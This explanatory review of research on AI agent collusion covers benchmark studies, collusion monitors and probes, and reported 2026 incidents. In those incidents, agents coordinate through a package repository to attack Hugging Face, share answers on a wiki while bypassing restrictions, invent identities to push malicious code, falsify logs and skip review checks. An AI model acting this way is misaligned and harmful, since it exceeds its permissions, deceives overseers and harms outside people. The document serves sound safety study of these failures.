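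Most of the results come from the ticket environment, which resembles how a software team divides work. Each ticket splits into jobs such as writing, testing, reviewing or documenting the code, and each agent takes one job. All agents can see the skills a job needs, its effort and its priority, but each agent's own skills and free hours are private. In one recorded run, an agent with design and security skills put its cost at 1.12 for reviewing a matching ticket and at 24 to 60 for any job on a ticket that needed other skills, so one poor allocation can outweigh many small gains.

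The hospital environment gives agents unequal powers. Most run a department, such as radiology or surgery, and schedule patients over a week. One agent, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. In the meeting environment, agents represent participants and try to agree on times that suit everyone.

### Two ordinary agents with a private channel

The main test measures whether a private channel is enough to start collusion. In the ticket environment, researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a channel the others could not read. They kept the task and its prompt the same, and neither told the pair to collude nor hinted at it. They ran each of 19 models on the same ten problems with and without the channel. In another condition, they told the pair to collude.

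A judge model also scored the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion central to the discussion). Each score was an average over three differently worded questions.

| Share of the 19 models | Channel only | Told to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition gained an advantage | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| Marked rise in collusive talk | 10.5% | 78.9% |

With only the channel, 11 models gained an advantage, but only 2 talked markedly more like conspirators. Nakamura and colleagues name the possible combinations of talk and results.

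| | Coalition gains | Coalition does not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

In a comparison of six models, GPT-4.1-mini was the example of hidden collusion. Its pairs increased their advantage by 18.5% over the baseline, while the judge found very little wrong. Kimi K2 was the example of collusion on paper. One of its agents, with no instruction to collude, wrote privately that it would claim a job a colleague had just confirmed, because "it maximizes our coalition value". Yet the Kimi pairs gained little from such plans. Researchers checked whether the good jobs were already taken when the pair chose, but better ones were still free. Letting the pair choose first made no significant difference.

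### Whether the advantage is more than chance

The two percentages are based on different standards, so comparing them may overstate how much unprompted collusion is hidden. A model counts as gaining an advantage if its average rose at all, but its talk counts only if it rose markedly. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of the 19 would go up about 32% of the time. At least 15, the number that gained when told to collude, would go up about 1% of the time.

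The significance tests in the appendix of Nakamura and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across the 19 models, the channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 is compatible with no effect or a small loss. These results suggest that unprompted collusion appears mainly in what the agents say, almost the opposite of what the percentages suggest. The rise in the judge's score is also small, since a score of 1 means only very weak hints.

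Ten problems per model are too few to rule out an effect in any single model, so the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 problems, again with and without the channel. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30), while its judge score rose by only 0.13. This is the best evidence so far for unprompted hidden collusion, but the researchers call it exploratory because they chose this model after it had already shown a large gain. Among 19 models, some will show large gains by chance, and if the 50 problems include the original ten, those chance results still raise the average. Testing a model chosen beforehand on a new set of problems would settle whether the effect is real.

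The judge is an imperfect measure too. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the judge ranked them much as the people did on whether collusion had occurred, but less so on whether agents had tried to tamper with others' decisions. The judge may also be reacting to style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one-line claims to jobs and got low scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote long messages about skills and costs and got higher ones. Collusive talk was easier to recognise in Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, where the players were rivals and 45.3% of 1,869 private messages mentioned secrecy.

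Models that talked more collusively did not gain more. Across the 19 models, the correlation was weakly negative and not significant, with or without instructions to collude. An owner who reads only messages would therefore pick out different models from one who checks only results. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel when not told to collude, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained little in every environment, even when told to collude.

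### Powerful roles, persuasion and network shape

In the hospital tests, a coalition's success depended heavily on who belonged to it. Researchers gave coalitions one of three goals: to gain quietly without hurting the total, to gain whatever the cost to others, or to lower the total even at their own expense. Coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their goals with every model tested. Coalitions of departments often failed because all they could do was schedule patients badly.

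When coalitions that included a provisioner pursued their own gain, the team did about as well as an honest one, whether or not the coalition had orders to protect the total. Only coalitions that set out to cause damage lowered the total by much, so an owner who watched overall performance would have missed the self-serving ones. In the billing service, the agent that assigns tickets or merges pull requests has a position like the provisioner's. It might do much of the same harm alone, so limiting its powers would help even if no coalition formed.

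More aggressive instructions did not make coalitions more effective. Kimi K2 agents did better with a short prompt that told them to maximise their joint reward than with longer prompts that also told them to deceive their colleagues.

Nakamura's team also tested three ways of persuading other agents to take worse jobs. Colluders presented a poor choice as helpful, claimed to be in charge, or offered a supposed favour. The team concludes that persuasion significantly reduced the coalition's regret in most networks, but the paper's table of averages does not support that. The table covers 27 combinations of three models, three tactics and three kinds of network.

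| Who could talk to whom | Combinations in which persuasion lowered the coalition's regret |
|---|---|
| Everyone through one central agent | 7 of 9 |
| Everyone with everyone | 3 of 9 |
| Random links | 3 of 9 |
| Total | 13 of 27 |

In the other 14 combinations, the coalition did worse with the tactic than without it. This was partly ordinary miscoordination, because colluders who made bold claims sometimes went for the same job and blocked each other. Each average comes from only five runs, so even the result for the centralised network needs repeating.

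In the meeting environment, several adversaries repeated the same lie about one colleague, for example that it would be away all week. Belief in the lie among other agents grew roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries repeating it. Nakamura and colleagues found that the lie often spread poorly where all agents could talk to each other directly or through one hub, because they could check it with each other in a step or two. The team's score fell less than the spread of the false belief would suggest, because one wrong belief about one participant does not ruin a whole timetable.

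### Two countermeasures

The first countermeasure is an auditor that reads the private channel. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 Mini agents told to collude, an auditor running on the same model looked for agents privately dividing up jobs and posted its findings on the public board. Nakamura and colleagues report that the audit cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 (p = 0.014). The interval around this effect is wide but excludes zero.

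The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about jobs, even a harmless one. This rule suits a team that is supposed to plan on the public board, but it would raise many false alarms in a codebase where A and C may legitimately settle details between themselves. The test included only pairs instructed to collude, so it did not measure how often the monitor flags honest pairs.

An owner must also be able to read the channel. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), committees of three to eight agents discussed a decision in public while some of them secretly pushed for the wrong option. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, so a monitor limited to the public discussion had nothing to find.

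The second countermeasure lets agents verify claims. Researchers gave every agent a record of the victim's true availability that the adversaries could not alter. The adversaries kept lying about as often, but the share of agents that believed them fell from 8 of 40 to 0 of 40. Checking took the agents little effort because the right answer was already in their prompts, and with 40 cases the true rate of belief could still be several per cent. The result does show that the agents trusted the record over repeated messages from colleagues. In the billing graph, a customer's signed contract could serve as that record when several agents insist that the customer accepts rounding down.

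Verification has an advantage over auditing because it doesn't require anyone to decide who is colluding. It stops honest mistakes as well as lies. It can't help with claims that have no trustworthy record to check them against, such as how busy an agent is or how hard it expects a ticket to be.

### Secrecy, membership and intent

A private channel gives two agents secrecy and an extra chance to talk. The extra messages alone may help them coordinate and choose better jobs than the others, without any ill will. Colosseum's comparison with a team that lacks the channel cannot separate the two effects. One test would give the pair an extra channel that everyone can read. If the advantage disappeared, secrecy was probably responsible, although the others could also have used what they read. A second test could divide all six agents into private pairs, so that no pair could exchange more messages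 than another.

Colosseum also gives agents the channel, so it can't show whether they would create one themselves, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

Calculating coalition advantage also requires knowing which agents are in the coalition. The researchers know because they chose the pair, but a repository's owner usually doesn't. Six agents form 15 pairs, and one pair will have the largest advantage even in an honest run. An owner could record the largest advantage in each of many honest runs and investigate only pairs whose advantage exceeds nearly all of those values. That requires many comparable runs, which a company rarely has for a real project.

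*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a method that tries to identify colluding agents by looking inside the models for concepts that two agents share with each other but with no other agent. The method needs no labelled examples of collusion, but when it separates two agents in a team of four from the other two, it can't tell which pair is colluding. It also assumes that all the agents run on the same model and have the same role, so it doesn't suit a team of authors and reviewers.

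Intent is the hardest thing to establish. If A and C take good tickets and leave B with a bad one, they may have planned it, or B may have chosen badly. Comparing the same model with and without the private channel removes the effect of consistent incompetence, since a weak model is weak in both conditions. The comparison cannot show whether a single episode was planned, but in a simulation researchers can rerun that episode without the private messages. Kimi's unused plans are also ambiguous, because an agent may have decided against a plan or been unable to carry it out. Testing whether the same agents can coordinate on an honest private goal would distinguish between these explanations.

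Mohsin and Rahman show that a collusion detector can easily end up detecting the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. Rose and colleagues had trained probes, which are small classifiers, to identify colluders from a model's internal activity. Probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to uninstructed collusion. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A new probe, trained with refusers among its examples, scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input.

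They then gave agents identical prompts and let each decide whether to join. A probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 without the instruction, so the model does contain some trace of the decision. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent groups, the probe caught 45% of attempts. It is too weak to rely on alone, but an auditor could use it to decide which of Colosseum's suspicious results to look at first.

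### Reviewers that learn to skip the evidence

The agents in Colosseum's ticket task choose only once, so coalition members can't return favours in a later round. Later studies use a repeated game by Shi, Zhang and Yang that is closer to code review. Two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work. They may accept it only after receiving the other's complete work log, but the log is far too long for the channel, so the rule always requires them to reject. However, they are rewarded for verdicts that match whether the work was correct.

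In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain why agents give up the rule. Their model, Qwen3.6-27B, did its tasks correctly about 87% of the time, and a matching verdict earned 10 points. Without the log, accepting therefore earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule was repeatedly told it had been wrong, wrote itself a note to be less strict, and began to accept, without any need for a bargain between agents. This pressure grows as agents get better at their tasks.

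*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what ends collusion once it has formed. For each of three models, the study saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents at the point when collusion had formed, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting work without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
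| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one agent was replaced, and with the reward off, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, while the newcomer never did. With the reward on, the newcomer usually learned to accept it too. Mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. This weakens the case for rotating reviewers at the billing company. If C has learned to treat a summary as good enough, it will do the same with its next partner.

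Collusion may be the wrong word for most of these pairs. An agent that keeps accepting when its partner refuses isn't keeping up its side of a deal. In most pairs, the two agents seem to have acquired the same bad habit separately, although a few openly agreed on it. The owner loses the check either way, but remedies for collusion, such as making partners distrust each other, would do little to change a habit. Changing the impossible rule worked at once. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the former colluders accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases.

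Cahyono chose only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the figures may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general. The study also covers only one game, and its rule was impossible to follow. Real review rules are rarely impossible to follow, though a limit on how much code C can read at once may come close.

Luo's team tried to train the model to stop accepting without the log. A correct verdict earns a point only if it is based on the log. Accepting without the log loses a point, and rejecting without it scores zero. In a test on ten new sequences of tasks, mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in the agents' own work. Once the log arrived, the model accepted as often as before, so it had not learned to refuse everything. It also kept to the rule when paired with an untrained partner that did not.

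The result comes from one model of moderate size, and the training needs software that can check whether the evidence arrived. In a repository, software could record whether C opened every changed file and ran the tests before approving, but not whether C understood the files.

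## Unsanctioned coordination through shared software in 2026

Colosseum left open whether agents would create a private channel for themselves. In three cases from 2026, agents did something close to that. OpenAI ran the agents in the first case and apparently the second, and a British government institute ran those in the third. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some began helping one another through a system they could all write to. Nobody designed these cases as experiments on collusion, so they lack comparison groups, and much of the evidence comes from the organisations whose agents misbehaved.

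### A package repository as a message board

OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can attack software. Each agent gets a target program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve data that proves it has broken in. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. The agents shared an internal package repository, a store of ready-made code from which they could install software.

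The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message in the repository asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI offers to the public.

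The agents had used an earlier message board. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found that agents were using the repository to exchange messages, but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents had a new board about two days later.

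Most agents on the board were looking for a general way to pass tasks they could not solve as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information there about how OpenAI scored the test. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had misunderstood the scoring, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their results.

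### Holds, vetoes and owners

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget found the board. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second became the main coordinator of the early projects. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator.

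The other 90% of assignments came from elsewhere, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, but many agents stopped at the same moment as the leaders of the attack, so the drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. A HOLD asked others to leave something alone, a VETO blocked a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a resource. These rules worked much like the advisory locks that coding agents use, and they ran into the same difficulties. In one case, an owner stopped answering after a file its team needed had disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate checked how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. In effect, the agents treated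 ownership as a lease that could expire if the owner stopped responding. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

Other attempts went badly. One agent announced a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent whose programs kept blocking a shared queue while it ignored requests to pause.

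Anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally set off an action while posting as another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, as Sarkar's system allows honest coding agents to do. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

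### Risking a task for the group

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, for example by crashing its run. The coordinator had long-running agents recruit volunteers, and the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. When one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it, another told it to honour its commitment, arguing that its score was already spoiled and the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent apparently went ahead, citing fairness. In an earlier case, a volunteer never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat its test.

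On the board, agents near the end of their runs often took the largest risks, although by the logic of cartels they had the least reason to do favours. This is partly because an agent that has nearly exhausted its budget and believes it will fail anyway gives up almost nothing by doing a favour. But one agent agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, although it too thought its chances might be close to zero. Other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some called this altruistic in their private reasoning.

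Their generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled the experiment minutes before finishing its task because it might have made the agent fail.

### Joining the attack, and refusing

On 11 July, an agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

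| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Technical aims concerning the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

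The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to gain something, and only a minority mentioned orders or loyalty. But the two motives are hard to separate, because finding out about the scoring had become a shared project on the board.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called it malicious and did not take part. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner. The request was vetoed as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), apparently by the same agent that had found the credentials and made access to Hugging Face possible.

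OpenAI quotes other agents that read the board and declined to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". It also says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, who published the same day, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the group, so OpenAI's account partly corrects his.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to reach anybody and did not look for one. The company with the billing service could at least give its agents an obvious place to report such behavior and instruct them to use it. That would remove one reason for not reporting, but these cases are too few to tell how many agents would report.

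### Answers on a German wiki

After the attack, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues searched the internet for traces of other agents. On 4 September they published about 18,000 posts on collusion.wiki. Most came from a German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous ten years.

The agents seem to have been answering timed questions with information from the web. Each usually received five questions, with plenty of time for the first but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. They were supposed to read the web but not write to it. Many received questions that earlier agents had already answered, so a posted answer could save a later agent most of the work.

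On 24 May the agents began posting lists of useful links. From 16 June they wrote to one another directly and made around 13,000 edits in a week. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged advice on bypassing their restrictions. When the wiki's administrator started deleting the pages, they made backup copies. They used more than 3,700 names, although one agent may have used several.

The evidence that OpenAI ran these agents is circumstantial but strong. Many gave themselves names that included "OpenAI", and nearly all their edits came from a cloud provider that OpenAI uses. People at internet addresses registered to OpenAI began to visit the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped the next day, apart from a brief return in July. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which two unnamed people say OpenAI officials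 had known about the wiki for weeks. Others told Reuters that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

Von Arx and her colleagues could see only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning, and don't know whether the questions were part of training or a test. It is also unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model which wiki to visit. If so, later agents would have known where to meet before any of them sent a message, and clearing the wiki would not have removed that knowledge.

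### Invented identities in a British test

The third case is much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

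| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's usual rate, because some runs influenced others and most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a pull request and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. According to an account that Willison quotes, one of them posed as another human who endorsed the change. Limiting each principal to one approval is meant to prevent this. When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI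 has found no resulting harm. But it warns that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being careful, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

One agent controlled all the invented identities, so they involved no coordination between agents. In other runs, agents did coordinate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, which draws on AISI's technical report, says that the agent deliberately published its account details so that others could use them.

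AISI cannot tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In the reasoning that iTnews quotes, the agent that submitted the code concluded that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have decided that the project's developers were part of the exercise.

### Why isolated agents coordinated

Impossible tasks explain much of what happened on OpenAI's board, evidently because agents that can't make progress look for help. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever answered correctly. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

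Most agents with an unsolved task still didn't join the board. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched, but if it was 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only some 1,200 agents took part. Participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, so an agent also needed time to explore. The other two cases show that an impossible task isn't necessary. The questions on the wiki were difficult mainly because of the time limit. In AISI's exercise, faulty prompts made some agents believe that no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

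OpenAI's second explanation is that it trains its models to split a task among subagents, which each take on part of the work and exchange messages through an official tool. OpenAI believes this habit spread to situations where it had not provided the tool. It found that during one training run of the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The training also rewarded some of this behaviour. These findings make the explanation plausible, but a proper test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the multi-agent tasks and one without, and compare them.

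Mythos 5's behaviour shows that the problem affects more than one company's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it. That explanation would reassure him, because a developer can change one kind of training. It would be more worrying if models learned to recruit others simply because recruiting helps with hard tasks of every kind.

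A third possible explanation is deference to peers. One agent had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as permission. One of OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training to collaborate might explain why they accepted such assignments. If they took a peer's message for a legitimate instruction, they were confused about who had authority over them, which is different from deciding to conspire.

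Anderson doubts that peers corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The others' example may only have given it an excuse. The rush to join on 11 July fits both views, since agents may have followed the crowd or responded sensibly to news that the attack worked. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing new agents the same technical news with and without the message that hundreds of others had joined.

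Most of the agents were copies of one model in nearly the same situation, which accounts well for inventions that appeared more than once. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had set up a smaller one five hours earlier. Two agents separately had the idea of a personal mailbox within about five hours of each other. The idea also spread by imitation when, about eight hours after the second mailbox appeared, an agent looked at yet another agent's mailbox and copied the pattern. The messages explain how the idea spread and how agents came to divide work, hand over notes and wait for each other.

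These explanations reinforce one another. An impossible task gave an agent a motive, a long budget gave it time, and training made asking for help seem natural. Because the agents were so alike, others were likely to notice the request and answer it. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed, and only the role of impossible tasks is supported by clear numbers.

### The limits of the investigations

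Both OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI, which improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. The results suggest that ordinary users would see such behaviour far less often, but they are less reassuring about research inside AI companies, where staff may need to run models without the usual safeguards.

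Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. On the second visit, their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third, they had about 1,300 transcripts and over 90% of the activity on the board. The main question they could not address was how training had produced the behaviour, because it was outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded the earlier boards and the July activity after the 13th.

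OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased many others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their findings. OpenAI's own technical report discloses less of the agents' thinking. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises it for including almost no verbatim reasoning.

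Nobody could read that many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and could have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. They could not rule out that it misled them. The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. These were always small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

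How the agents were selected may matter most for explaining why they coordinated. OpenAI chose the main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so the set would not include an agent that cheated alone, gave up on an impossible task or kept to the rules. According to the report, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined the attack, but these transcripts don't show how many of OpenAI's agents would have joined if they had known about it. To estimate that, investigators would need a random sample of all the agents from the same tests.

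### Collusion or shared cheating

The agents on the wiki passed each other answers that they were supposed to find separately. This was collusion, defined as coordination that serves the agents' goal against the owner's. Von Arx and her colleagues use the word in almost the same sense. If a thousand copies of a model each discovered the same forbidden shortcut independently, they would be cheating but not colluding. Still, the collusion on the wiki was loose, because an agent could copy an answer for its own benefit and owe nothing to whoever had posted it.

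Agents on the OpenAI board went further. They accepted assignments, waited when others asked them to, kept promises they regretted and sometimes gave up their own chances, with little sign of the punishments that hold a cartel together. The board also produced results that its members could not have reached separately, and Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved several of them. Without the board, many of these agents would probably still have tried to cheat, but an attack of that size on Hugging Face would have been unlikely.

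In AISI's exercise, only the offer of help and the reused accounts could count as collusion. The attempt to deceive the maintainer was more dangerous, but it needed only one agent.

The distinction affects which remedy will work for an owner. Better tasks and a safe way to give up reduce every kind of cheating. Giving each agent different questions would have made most of the answers on the wiki useless to the others. It would have done little on OpenAI's board, where agents with different tasks were looking for one method that would work for all of them. Blocking direct messages would not isolate the billing company's agents as long as they all write to the same repository, graph and package store. The company would have to restrict what each agent can write there and to review all the agents' activity together, because one agent's record may contain only a request for help or a harmless-looking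 file.
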